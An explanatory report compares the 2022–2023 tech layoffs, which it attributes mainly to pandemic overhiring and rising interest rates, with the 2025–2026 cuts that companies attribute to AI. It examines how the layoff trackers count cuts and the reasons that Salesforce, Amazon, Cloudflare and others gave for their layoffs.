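# How the AI-driven tech layoffs of 2025–2026 differ from the cuts of 2022–2023

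## What are the two waves of tech layoffs, and how large is each?

Technology companies have cut tens of thousands of jobs every year since 2022, and commentators now sort those cuts into two waves. The 2022–2023 wave ran from early 2022 to the end of 2023 and peaked in January 2023. *Tech layoffs in 2023 are already one-third of last year's number* (Morris, 2023) reported 54,101 cuts in the first twenty days of that month, including 12,000 at Google. The 2025–2026 wave began in early 2025 and had not ended by December 2026. Oracle, Amazon, Dell and Meta made its largest cuts in 2026.

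Most journalists who covered the second wave treated it as a different kind of event from the first. In late May 2026, Business Today's *May Mayhem 2026* (2026) attributed most of that year's layoffs to artificial intelligence. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026), from the same month, also put AI first among the causes and described an industry cutting jobs to fund it. In June, Read's *Flatter, leaner, more technical* (2026) compared the tech company of 2021, with its cheap capital, rapid hiring and many layers of coordination, with the flatter company of 2026. A little later, Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) drew the contrast most fully. It attributed earlier downturns to weak demand and the present one to companies spending billions on AI infrastructure while removing layers of management, merging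 teams and automating some functions.

This contrast combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that companies made the earlier cuts because they had hired too many people during the pandemic and the economy then turned, whereas they are making the current cuts because of AI. The second is that companies are now flattening, which means removing layers of management between the chief executive and the staff who do the work. If so, middle managers should make up a larger share of those who lose their jobs than they did in 2022 and 2023. The third is that the first wave left the same companies with fewer staff, while the second leaves companies with small teams built around AI. The University of Sydney (2026) proposed a simple test of this last claim. If Meta, Microsoft and their peers only pocket the payroll savings, "the cynics were right"; if they hire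 people with different skills and redesign how the work gets done, the case for useful AI looks good.

TechSpot and Free Press Journal both contrast the two waves, but they also attribute the second partly to overhiring, which is supposed to distinguish the first. TechSpot named overhiring as a significant factor in the 2026 cuts, and Free Press Journal listed a lingering correction of post-pandemic hiring among the forces behind them.

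### What the trackers count

The size of each wave is harder to establish than the headlines suggest. Journalists take their totals from layoff trackers, which are running counts of job cuts compiled from announcements, press reports or filings. Four trackers supply nearly all the figures in circulation.

Layoffs.fyi is the best-known layoff tracker. Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, has maintained it since March 2020, and it covers more than 2,900 tech companies worldwide. Lee adds a layoff when the media have reported it, the company has announced it or he can otherwise verify it. He leaves out rumours, so he describes his totals as a likely undercount.

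Crunchbase, which sells data on startups and their investors, keeps a narrower tally that covers tech companies based in the United States. TechTarget's *AI, economic pressures and other causes of Big Tech layoffs* (2026) gives Crunchbase's yearly figures as approximate counts.

TrueUp, a tech jobs site, gathers layoff reports from tech companies around the world and estimates a monthly total. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) points out that TrueUp's figure includes cuts that companies have announced but not carried out.

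Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month it publishes the job cuts that US-based employers in thirty industries, including technology, say they plan to make, along with the reasons they give, including AI. Because it covers the whole economy by a single method, it is the only one of the four sources that can show whether tech's job cuts are unusual compared with those in other industries.

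All four count layoffs by employer, not by occupation. They include a recruiter or sales manager laid off by a software company but exclude a programmer laid off by a bank. The figure of 196,000 tech layoffs is therefore not the number of engineers who lost their jobs.

Geographic coverage explains less of the disagreement between the trackers than one would expect. For 2025, Challenger counted about 154,000 tech cuts by US-based employers alone, more than the roughly 123,000 Lee counted worldwide. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) gave a still higher figure for the whole world by late October, based on a tally that merged several sources. About two-thirds of those cuts were at US-based firms.

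A better explanation is that trackers treat planned cuts differently. An announced job cut is a job an employer says it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has left yet, and some employers announce cuts years ahead. TechTarget's *Tech sector layoffs explained* (2026) mentions HP's plan to cut 6,000 roles by the end of its 2028 fiscal year. TrueUp's chart for May 2026 showed a large block of PayPal layoffs, but according to TechSpot, the company planned to cut about a fifth of its workforce, perhaps 4,760 people, over two to three years. A tracker that counts the whole plan on the day it is announced will at first report many more layoffs than one that waits for people to lose their jobs.

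The trackers also define the tech industry differently. Challenger's technology total excludes financial technology (15,034 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026) and media (6,305 cuts), which it counts as separate categories. Lee's list includes PayPal and the payments company Block, as well as the food delivery company Zomato and the electric carmaker Lucid Motors.

Finally, Lee's totals change after publication. *There's only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster* (Morris, 2023) put his total for 2022 at 153,160 in the first days of 2023, and later entries raised it to 164,969. The totals can also fall. In August 2026 TechTarget reported 127,180 layoffs at 284 companies for the year to date, and on 2 September Free Press Journal reported 123,305 at 289 companies. Since the number of companies rose while the number of layoffs fell, Lee must have revised some entries downwards.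 Oracle's may be one of them. *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) put the company's April cut at 30,000, whereas Lee's list in September showed close to 21,000 for the year. A correction of that size would more than explain the drop.

### The totals by year

The table below uses the latest figure for each count. The Layoffs.fyi figures come from IEEE ComSoc for 2022, TechTarget for 2023 and 2024, and Free Press Journal for 2025 and 2026. The Crunchbase column comes from TechTarget, and the TrueUp figure comes from Gonzales. Challenger's technology totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Fortune (2026), and its 2026 total comes from the firm's monthly release, Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

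| Year | Layoffs.fyi (worldwide) | Crunchbase (US-based tech companies) | Challenger (plans of US-based tech employers) | TrueUp (worldwide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 164,969 | 93,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | 264,320 | 191,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 95,667 | about 134,000 | – |
| 2025 | 122,606 | 127,000 | about 154,000 | – |
| 2026 | 123,305 (to 2 September) | – | 178,450 (to end of November) | 196,349 (to 23 October) |

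The table's figures can be compared within a column but not across columns. TrueUp's 196,349 for 2026 is higher than Lee's 164,969 for 2022, but by Lee's own count, layoffs in 2026 had not passed the 2022 total as of early September.

In the Layoffs.fyi column, the first wave is larger, with about 429,000 layoffs over two years, compared with about 246,000 from January 2025 to the start of September 2026. That is roughly 17,900 per month against 12,300. The second wave would need another 183,000 layoffs in the last four months of 2026 to match the first, and the autumn was quiet. EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026) reported an October total of little more than 5,000, even though that tally mixed announced plans with reported figures and tracker entries.

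The first wave also had the higher monthly peak. Lee's tracker recorded just over 46,000 layoffs in March 2026, the most in any of that year's first five months, according to IANS's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026). In January 2023, layoffs had passed that number by the 20th.

Crunchbase's figures support the same conclusion, though less strongly. It counts 284,000 layoffs in the first wave and 127,000 in 2025, so the second wave would need another 157,000 in 2026 to match the first.

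By Challenger's count, US tech employers may have announced more cuts in the second wave than in the first, even though the worldwide count of verified layoffs is much lower for the second. Challenger's technology total has risen each year since 2024, and 2025 and 2026 together already come to about 332,000 planned cuts. Only the first quarter allows a firm comparison with the first wave. Bloomberg Government's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) reported more than 52,000 tech cuts in the first three months of 2026, the most for a first quarter since 2023, so the first quarter of 2023 was worse, as it was on Lee's count. But that quarter was the peak of the first wave, and 2022 began slowly, so it is a poor guide to the two years as a whole.

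The trackers differ on whether tech layoffs rose or fell in 2025. Lee's worldwide count fell by a fifth from the year before, while the Crunchbase and Challenger counts, which cover only US-based employers, rose by a third and by 15% respectively. Cuts may have shifted towards American companies, or large companies may have announced more layoffs while small ones attracted less notice. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

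The second has some support, because the number of companies involved has changed far more than the number of people. IEEE ComSoc, using Lee's tracker, lists 1,061 companies with layoffs in 2022, 1,186 in 2023, 551 in 2024 and 278 in 2025. That works out to an average of about 155 job cuts per company in 2022, about 220 in 2023 and about 440 in 2025. In 2026, Oracle, Amazon, Dell and Meta accounted for nearly half of all the layoffs Lee had recorded by early September.

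Lee's history of the first wave fits this. He told Helhoski and VanderKnyff that startups made most of the cuts at the beginning of 2022, and larger companies followed only towards the end of that year. Part of the fall in the number of companies may still be an artefact of reporting, since a layoff of thirty people at a startup was news in 2022 and may not be now. Even allowing for that, a few very large employers made most of the cuts in the second wave. Their stated reasons therefore matter a lot to any account of its causes, and a single decision at one of them can swing a month's figures. In January 2026 Challenger recorded 22,291 tech cuts, most of them from one announcement of 16,000 at Amazon.

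### Tech and the rest of the economy

Tech job cuts rose in 2026 while cuts across the whole economy fell, so the general economy alone doesn't explain them. Blumenfeld reports that US-based employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Tech companies announced 178,450 of those cuts, 16% more than a year earlier and far more than any other industry. Their share of all announced cuts rose from about 13% to 26%.

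The 41% needs some care because 2025 was an unusual year. About 308,000 of the 1.2 million cuts announced that year were in government, Fortune reported, many of them due to DOGE, the federal cost-cutting drive led by Elon Musk. In 2026 government cuts fell by 92%, which accounts for more than half of the overall decline. Retail and warehousing cuts each fell by 77% and account for most of the rest. Announced cuts fell by somewhat less than a quarter excluding government, and by about a third excluding both government and technology. Tech therefore moved against the overall trend in every version of the comparison, but the gap is narrower than the headline figures suggest.

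Announced cuts also rose outside tech. Nine of Challenger's thirty industries announced more cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. Cuts rose 172% in transportation, 133% in insurance and 254% in financial technology, compared with 16% in technology, though those three industries started from much lower totals. If conditions inside the tech industry alone explained its cuts, the increases elsewhere would have to be a coincidence.

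The tech cuts were also spread unevenly across the months. *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (James, 2026) reports Challenger's count for May as 38,242, more than a fifth of the eleven-month total. May and the first quarter together account for half of that total. By November, monthly tech cuts had fallen to 6,949, 44% below the previous November, and consumer products companies had replaced tech at the top of the monthly list.

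### Is 2024 a gap between two waves?

Tech layoffs continued through 2024, the year between the two waves. Lee's tracker recorded 152,922 that year, more than in 2025, when the second wave is supposed to have begun. Nearly 75,000 of them came before the end of April, at 266 companies, so the year opened as a continuation of 2023. In February 2024 Brent Thill, who covers technology companies for the investment bank Jefferies, expected the layoffs to go on and perhaps get worse, because each company that managed with fewer staff encouraged others to try. "It's become contagious," he said, in remarks that Fortune (2024) reprinted.

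*500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released* (Dash, 2026) treats all the layoffs since the chatbot's release in late 2022 as one wave of half a million, rather than two. Dash adds that AI is not now doing the work of the people who lost their jobs. His count is consistent with Lee's totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 540,000.

The case for two waves rests on a fall in layoffs followed by a rise. Crunchbase's count halved between 2023 and 2024, then rose by a third. Lee's count fell by 42%, and the number of companies making cuts fell by more than half. His count rose later, from 10,577 layoffs in May 2025 to 28,889 in May 2026, so it hardly shows a second wave until 2026. Challenger's series climbs after 2024 without a trough. Its May 2026 figure was the highest in two years, which implies that at least one month in 2024 was higher, so that year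 was not uniformly calm.

Writers who accept the contrast between the two waves also disagree about when the second began. TechTarget puts the start a year earlier, in 2024, when it says AI became a factor. It attributes the cuts of 2022 and 2023 to economic worries.

The counts fit two peaks with heavy layoffs between them better than they fit two separate events. Every tracker recorded at least 90,000 tech job cuts in each full year after 2021. The start of 2025 is a usable dividing line, but the totals don't show that the causes of layoffs changed then. A company that was still correcting its pandemic hiring in 2024 could easily have been doing so in 2025, when it could also attribute the cuts to AI.

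## Why did tech companies cut jobs in 2022 and 2023?

Tech companies cut jobs in 2022 and 2023 mainly because they had hired for a boom that then ended. Demand for online services jumped during the pandemic, and companies hired as though demand would keep growing at the same pace. In 2022 growth slowed, borrowing became expensive and investors began to ask for profit. Most of the chief executives involved said so at the time. Some people also attribute the cuts to less familiar causes, such as a change in US tax law that made software developers more expensive to employ, and imitation among companies.

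### Pandemic demand and pandemic overhiring

When lockdowns began in 2020, people moved their shopping, work and social lives online. Retailers needed more online advertising, and employers needed software for staff working at home. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021 and earns nearly all its money from advertising, increased its revenue by 22% in 2020 and by 37% in 2021.

Companies hire ahead of demand because recruiting an engineer takes months and training one takes longer. They therefore base staff numbers on the revenue they expect in a year or two. If that revenue doesn't arrive, they still have to pay the salaries it was meant to cover.

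The hiring was very large even by the industry's standards. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft added 58,000 employees between mid-2020 and mid-2022, compared with 34,000 over two years at the height of the previous boom. Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew from 156,500 employees to 190,234 during 2022 alone. The business software company Salesforce had 49,000 employees in January 2020, according to *Tech giants Amazon and Salesforce lay off tens of thousands of workers* (Liedtke and Chapman, 2023). Three years later it cut 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, so it must have grown to about 80,000. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Amazon added 810,000 people from 2019 to 2021, roughly doubling its workforce, though most of them worked in warehouses and shops.

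The table compares each company's first large cut with the staff it had added. The Alphabet and Meta rows use figures from fDi Intelligence, and the Microsoft row uses the estimate in Michigan Public (2023) of 75,000 hires since 2019.

| Company | Staff added before the cuts | Growth | First large cut | Cut as a share of staff added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 810,000 (2019–2021) | about 100% | 18,000 | 2% |
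| Alphabet | about 71,000 (2019–2022) | about 60% | 12,000 | 17% |
| Microsoft | about 75,000 (2019–2022) | about 50% | 10,000 | 13% |
| Salesforce | about 31,000 (2020–2022) | about 63% | 8,000 | 26% |
| Meta | 41,540 (2019–2022) | 92% | 11,000 | 26% |

Excluding Amazon and its warehouses, the other four companies cut 41,000 jobs after adding about 219,000, so they reversed less than a fifth of their hiring. Asharq Al-Awsat calculated that they reversed a third, but it counted new staff only up to 2021, and all four companies kept hiring in 2022.

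Such a small reversal could mean that most of the new staff had useful work, since demand fell back towards its old trend, not to its 2019 level. It could also mean that the companies postponed many of the cuts needed to correct their overhiring, which would explain why overhiring is still cited as a cause of the 2025–2026 layoffs.

Four of the five chief executives admitted to hiring too fast or for conditions that had changed. Marc Benioff of Salesforce wrote that "we hired too many people leading into this economic downturn". In Google's *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*, Sundar Pichai told staff that the company had "hired for a different economic reality than the one we face today". Andy Jassy of Amazon blamed the uncertain economy and several years of rapid hiring, as he had in November 2022. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the fullest admission. Satya Nadella of Microsoft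 did not mention overhiring. He wrote in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* (2023) that customers had sped up their digital spending during the pandemic and were now trying "to do more with less".

### Interest rates, advertising and fear of recession

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, held its main interest rate near zero from March 2020 to March 2022, then raised it to 5.25–5.5% by July 2023 to bring down inflation.

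Higher rates hurt startups first, because most spend more than they earn and depend on investors for the difference. When interest rates rise, a distant profit is worth less to investors today. At 1% a year, a profit of $100 ten years from now is worth about $91 today. At 5% it is worth about $61. As rates rose, investors paid less for companies whose profits lay far ahead, and startups that had counted on raising more money had to make their existing cash last. Payroll is usually a startup's largest cost, so many cut it, which helps explain why startups led the first wave. Roger Lee told Helhoski and VanderKnyff that cheap money and pandemic demand both reversed in early 2022.

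The largest companies had little need to borrow. Meta ended 2022 with $40.7 billion in cash and securities, after spending $27.9 billion that year buying back its own shares. Higher rates affected them indirectly, through cautious customers and falling share prices. Rising US rates also helped strengthen the dollar, which reduced the value of their foreign sales. Meta's revenue fell by 1% in 2022, but at the previous year's exchange rates it would have risen by 4%.

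Advertising weakened at the same time. Businesses that expect a slowdown often cut advertising early because they can do it in days and without laying anyone off. Meta and Google sell most of their advertising space by auction, so the price drops when advertisers bid less. Meta (2023) reported showing 18% more ads in 2022 than in 2021, but at an average price 16% lower, so its advertising revenue fell by 1%. Google's advertising revenue fell from $61.2 billion in the last quarter of 2021 to $59.0 billion a year later.

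Those falls were small and followed an exceptional year. Meta's average price per ad had risen 24% in 2021, so even in 2022 it was about 4% higher than in 2020. Advertising stopped growing but did not collapse, though stalled growth is still a serious problem for a company that has hired in expectation of more.

The slump also had causes besides the economy. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused, which made it harder for Meta to target ads and to show advertisers that the ads worked. Zuckerberg listed this "ads signal loss" among the causes of Meta's trouble, along with stronger competition.

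Microsoft and Salesforce sell mostly software and cloud services, so the advertising slump also does little to explain their job cuts. Their business customers had bought a great deal in 2020 and 2021 and were now cutting their spending. Microsoft expected sales growth of 2% for the last quarter of 2022, after 11% in the quarter before, according to CRN's *Satya Nadella Confirms 10,000 Microsoft Layoffs*.

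Companies also feared a recession. Layoffs save money only after the company has paid severance, so a company that expects a recession has a reason to cut jobs before its sales fall. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft and Amazon began cutting a combined 28,000 jobs on 18 January 2023, and that both gave slowing sales and a possible recession as reasons.

The US recession that tech companies feared did not arrive in 2022 or 2023. Unemployment was 3.5% in late 2022, and Bove (2023) observed in *Salesforce cuts 10% of staff in layoffs* that employers were still hiring more people than they dismissed. The layoffs were mainly in sectors that had overextended themselves. This suggests that overhiring explains the cuts better than the general economy does, because a broad downturn should also have caused heavy cuts in industries that had hired with more restraint. Fear of a recession can still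 explain why so many companies made cuts that winter instead of waiting.

### Investors ask for profit

While interest rates were close to zero, investors rewarded tech companies for growing, even at a loss. Once rates rose, investors wanted profit sooner. Cutting payroll is one of the quickest ways to raise profit, because it works even when revenue is flat.

When Salesforce announced its layoffs, it had lost more than half its market value since November 2021. Activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes in how a company is run, had been calling for greater efficiency (Lev-Ram, 2023). Salesforce's shares rose nearly 4% on the day of the announcement. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the layoffs "a smart poker move" to protect profit margins.

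Alphabet faced similar pressure. PC Gamer's *Google lays off 12,000 blaming 'different economic reality'* mentioned an investor with a stake of about $6 billion who had approached Pichai in November 2022. The investor was TCI, a London hedge fund, which wrote that Alphabet should employ fewer people and pay them less. Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs two months later. TCI may have influenced the decision, but Alphabet's growth had already slowed sharply, and the company might have made the same cut anyway.

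### Meta from 2019 to 2023

Meta's accounts show in more detail how these causes combined. In the table, revenue and profit come from Facebook (2021), Meta (2023) and Meta (2024). The staff numbers for 2019 and 2021 come from the company's results for those years, and the dividend-adjusted share prices come from Macrotrends' *Meta Platforms* (2024).

| Year | Employees at year end | Revenue | Net profit | Share price at year end |
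|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44,942 | $70.7 billion | $18.5 billion | $205 |
| 2020 | 58,604 | $86.0 billion | $29.1 billion | $273 |
| 2021 | 71,970 | $117.9 billion | $39.4 billion | $336 |
| 2022 | 86,482 | $116.6 billion | $23.2 billion | $120 |
| 2023 | 67,317 | $134.9 billion | $39.1 billion | $353 |

Meta's workforce grew by 60% in the two years to the end of 2021, but its revenue grew by 67%, so its hiring did not look excessive. In 2022 revenue stopped growing and Meta kept hiring. By September it had more than 87,000 employees, at least 15,000 more than in January. In November it laid off 11,000 people, fewer than it had added that year.

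Meta's operating profit (profit before interest and tax) fell by $17.8 billion in 2022. Lower revenue accounted for only $1.3 billion of the fall. The other $16.5 billion came from higher costs, mostly research and development, which rose by $10.7 billion. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality headset division, lost $13.7 billion, up from $10.2 billion in 2021. Closing offices, abandoning data-centre projects and paying severance cost another $4.6 billion. Weak advertising reduced profit so much because Meta had let its costs grow as though revenue would keep rising.

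In the first half of 2022, before its layoffs, Meta reduced its hiring targets and tightened performance standards that it had relaxed during the pandemic, according to NDTV's *She Survived Meta Layoffs. Her Entire Team Didn't*. Mark Zuckerberg told employees that there were probably "a bunch of people at the company who shouldn't be here". On 9 November he cut 13% of the workforce, and recruiters lost a disproportionate share of the jobs. DW's *Meta cuts 11,000 jobs, Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to staff* reported that Meta's shares were then trading at around $100, down from more than $300 a year earlier.

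In *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* (2022), Zuckerberg wrote that he had raised spending because he, like many others, expected the pandemic's shift online to be permanent. "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that," he wrote. But in January 2021 Facebook's finance chief had warned investors that the shift to online commerce might slow or reverse, and that Apple's changes would make ads harder to target. Meta added almost 28,000 employees after that warning, so Zuckerberg's mistake was mainly to bet against a risk his company had already identified.

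In March 2023 Zuckerberg announced another 10,000 job cuts, this time also removing some layers of management. Fortune (2023) attributed Meta's difficulties to rising interest rates, slower advertising and shareholders' criticism of its spending on the metaverse, the virtual world that Reality Labs was building. But Meta's position had already begun to improve. On 2 February, after Zuckerberg promised to keep the company lean, its shares were rising sharply enough to add about $90 billion to its market value in one day, Fortune (2023) reported. The layoffs don't fully explain the rise, because Meta had also lowered its forecast of expenses and approved another $40 billion of share buybacks. Still, investors had clearly welcomed lower costs, and their approval probably influenced the March cuts more than the November ones.

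Meta's revenue grew by 16% in 2023, while its costs rose by only 1%. Operating profit recovered to within $2 million of its 2021 level. The two rounds of cuts had reversed all of the company's net hiring from 2022 and about a third from 2021, but it still employed 50% more people than at the end of 2019.

### The tax change for research salaries

Some founders and tax specialists blame part of the first wave on Section 174 of the US tax code, which governs how companies deduct research costs. Before 2022, a company could deduct a software developer's whole salary in the year it was paid. Congress ended this in the 2017 tax law to recover some of the revenue lost through that law's tax cuts, but delayed the change until 2022. Companies then had to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and fifteen for research abroad. Because the law treats spending as though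 it occurs in the middle of the year, a company could deduct only a tenth of its domestic research costs in the first year.

A company could therefore owe tax without making a profit. Suppose a startup earns $5 million, pays its American developers $4 million and spends $1 million on everything else. With no profit, it would have owed no tax under the old rule. Under the new rule it can deduct the $1 million but only $400,000 of the salaries, which leaves a taxable income of $3.6 million. At the federal rate of 21%, it owes $756,000. It doesn't have that money, so it must borrow it, raise it from investors or cut costs. Five developers at $150,000 each cost about as much as the tax bill.

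The tax bill shrinks as older salaries become deductible. If the startup's income and spending stay the same, it owes $588,000 in the second year and nothing from the sixth year on. By then it has paid $2.1 million in tax without making a profit. It gets the money back only as it reduces its research spending and uses up the remaining deductions.

The change matters much less for a company with plenty of cash, because the deduction is only delayed. For a developer with a salary of $100,000, the company pays $18,900 more tax in the first year than under the old rule, but it recovers all of this over the next five years. At an interest rate of 5%, the delay costs the company only about $2,400 in today's money, which is hardly a reason to dismiss someone. A startup about to run out of cash may not have the $18,900, although many startups could offset most of their taxable income with losses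 from earlier years.

Meta's tax payments give a rough idea of the new rule's effect on a large company. Meta paid $6.4 billion in income tax in 2022, less than in 2021, but its payments rose from 18% to 22% of its profit before tax. If the new rule caused that entire rise, it cost Meta about $1.2 billion in cash that year, far less than the increase in its other costs.

The rule also poorly explains who lost their jobs and when. Recruiters' pay is not a research cost, yet recruiters were among the people Meta cut most heavily. None of the five chief executives mentioned the tax when they announced their layoffs. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, effective from the start of that year, while leaving the fifteen-year rule for foreign research in place. If Section 174 had been a main cause of tech layoffs, they should have eased in the United States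 after that, but Challenger's count of tech cuts kept rising. The rule probably pushed some small software companies into layoffs in 2022 and 2023, and it added a little to the cost of developers everywhere, but it cannot explain the large cuts that make up most of the totals.

### Did companies copy one another?

Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford's business school, told the university's news service in December 2022 that the tech layoffs were a case of social contagion, in which companies cut jobs because other companies are doing so. He accepted that Meta had probably overhired, but denied that this was why it was laying people off, since Meta and its peers were making money and could afford to keep their staff. He added that layoffs often fail to achieve what executives want, because severance is expensive, the remaining staff become less productive,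 and companies sometimes have to hire again soon afterwards.

The timing of the cuts is consistent with his argument. Twitter, Lyft and Meta made large cuts in November 2022, according to a list compiled by Fortune (2023). Amazon and Salesforce announced theirs on the same day in January 2023, and Microsoft and Google followed within two days of each other later that month. Executives also gave similar explanations, and Oman Observer's *Layoffs at tech giants reverse small part of a pandemic hiring spree* remarked on their shared apologetic tone. Chief executives also have reason to imitate their rivals, because they attract less blame for layoffs when other companies are making them and may face awkward questions from investors if they hold back.

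But companies hit by the same shock will also cut jobs at around the same time without copying each other. All of these companies had hired during the same boom and faced the same rise in interest rates. Budget schedules also affect the timing of cuts. Jassy described Amazon's cuts as the result of its annual planning for 2023, and many companies set their budgets at that time of year.

Apple's executives read the same news as other tech executives and answered to many of the same investors, but Apple made no mass layoffs in 2022 or 2023. It had expanded its workforce by only about a fifth between 2019 and 2022. If imitation alone had driven the cuts, Apple should have made them too. Apple is only one company, and its business differs from Meta's or Amazon's, but its case suggests that imitation led to layoffs mainly at companies that already had too many staff.

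Meta's results in 2023 also count against the strong form of Pfeffer's claim. The company increased its revenue by 16% with 22% fewer employees, which would have been difficult if the people it dismissed had been essential to its business. His claim that these companies were not forced to cut is better supported, since Meta made a profit of $23.2 billion in its worst year. Overhiring left companies with staff they could do without, and their rivals' layoffs may have influenced when they cut jobs and how many.

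### Could AI have played a part?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after Meta's first layoffs. By 20 January 2023, 51 days after the release, Lee's tracker had recorded about half of the layoffs in the first wave. That was too little time for companies to test a new chatbot, reorganise their work around it and choose tens of thousands of people to dismiss. Programmers already had AI tools such as GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, but these mostly suggested the next few lines of code.

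ChatGPT's release date does less to rule out AI as a cause of layoffs in the rest of 2023, when companies had longer to try the technology. But the large cuts early that year resulted from problems that predated ChatGPT, and the executives who announced them did not say that AI could do the departing employees' work.

Executives did describe AI as an investment. Nadella called it "the next major wave of computing" in his layoff message, and five days later Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Pichai wrote of a "substantial opportunity" in AI in the email announcing 12,000 job cuts. In March 2023 Zuckerberg called AI Meta's largest single investment. Some of the money saved on salaries may therefore have gone to AI, particularly at Microsoft, where Nadella said the company was moving capital and talent towards areas of long-term growth.

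There is little sign that AI spending forced Meta's job cuts, since the company was scaling back its building plans at the same time. It cancelled several data-centre projects in late 2022 while it switched to a cheaper design that could also run AI, and its capital expenditure fell from $32.0 billion in 2022 to $28.1 billion in 2023.

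## What reasons do companies give for the cuts of 2025 and 2026?

Companies that cut jobs in 2025 and 2026 gave four kinds of reason, three of which involve AI. Some said that AI was already doing work their employees used to do. Others expected it to do that work later. Some were moving money from salaries into AI, and others said they were reorganising to act faster. Many announcements mix these reasons, but only the first is a claim that AI has already replaced workers. The most widely quoted statistic, Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts (those for which the employer names AI as a reason), doesn't separate cuts explained this way from cuts based on what companies expect AI to do.

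### Four kinds of stated reason

Salesforce made the clearest claim that AI was already doing the work. In a podcast interview in late summer 2025, Marc Benioff said the company had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were handling a large share of customers' questions.

Outsiders can test this claim more easily than most, because Benioff named the job, the tool and the number of people. Salesforce had 4,000 fewer support posts, but it did not lay off 4,000 people. It later said that its AI agents had reduced the number of support cases, and that it had stopped filling support vacancies and moved hundreds of people into other work, such as sales. Benioff also had a product to promote, because Salesforce sells the same agents to other companies as Agentforce, and a smaller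 support department helps advertise them.

Other employers cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. The payments company Visa announced a 7% job reduction in July 2026 and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026). In November the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reported that the company named AI among its reasons. Even an honest forecast can be wrong, and the company may then have to hire again. Procter & Gamble has four years to see whether its forecast is right, whereas a company that dismisses people at once has to manage without them before it knows whether the technology can do the work.

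Cloudflare, whose network speeds up websites and protects them from attack, cut about 20% of its staff in May 2026, after reporting record revenue. It presented the cut as a reorganisation around AI agents that its employees were already using. This reason is harder to classify, because the change was already under way but the size of the cut also depends on a forecast that the remaining staff can run a growing business. Record revenue rules out falling sales, which many companies blamed in 2022, but Cloudflare may still have wanted to save money, since it had made a net loss every year since it listed its shares in 2019.

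Cisco, which makes networking equipment, cut roughly 4,000 jobs in 2026 while moving investment towards AI. A company can cite this shift in investment even if AI can't do any of the work its dismissed employees did. It only has to believe that money will earn more if spent on AI products or equipment than on their salaries. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said AI was replacing the money for these roles, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. He was commenting on April figures that CBS News covered in *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*. Meta's 2026 layoffs, which came as its capital spending was rising, belong at least partly in this group.

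Companies have long explained layoffs as a way to move money to more promising businesses. Cisco cut about 5% of its workforce in February 2024 and another 7% that August, both times saying it wanted to invest more in areas with better prospects. Satya Nadella gave a similar reason for Microsoft's layoffs in January 2023. By 2026, a larger share of the money was going to AI.

Amazon's explanation changed several times. In June 2025 Andy Jassy told employees that he expected AI to reduce Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. On 28 October Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that Amazon needed fewer layers to move quickly. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed the company's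 culture, saying that years of fast growth had left it with too many people and layers. In January 2026 Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs, and Galetti told staff that the company was removing layers and bureaucracy.

These explanations can be compatible. A company may want to make decisions faster because it expects AI to make its competitors faster. But in January 2023, Jassy blamed Amazon's cuts on the uncertain economy and rapid hiring, and when he explained October's cuts he dropped only the economy. So one of the largest employers in the second wave has partly blamed the same growth for its cuts in both waves.

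### How Challenger assigns a reason

Challenger, Gray & Christmas classifies each job cut by the reason the employer gives. Its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) lists 26 reasons for the year, from artificial intelligence and restructuring to avian flu. The numbers for these reasons add up exactly to the total of 529,914 cuts, so Challenger counts each job under only one, even when an employer's memo mentions AI, cost and bureaucracy.

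Two cases from July 2026 show how Challenger classifies cuts. It filed Visa's under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated the posts of twelve nurses who reviewed whether patients' care was justified, after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said that Montefiore was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called "misleading". Datavant does advertise AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger filed the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". This heading is for cases in which the employer gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI.

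Montefiore already had new software when the nurses lost their posts, while Visa was describing a future change. Yet only Visa's cuts count as AI-attributed. That label depends on what an employer is willing to say, so it is weak evidence of what the technology can do.

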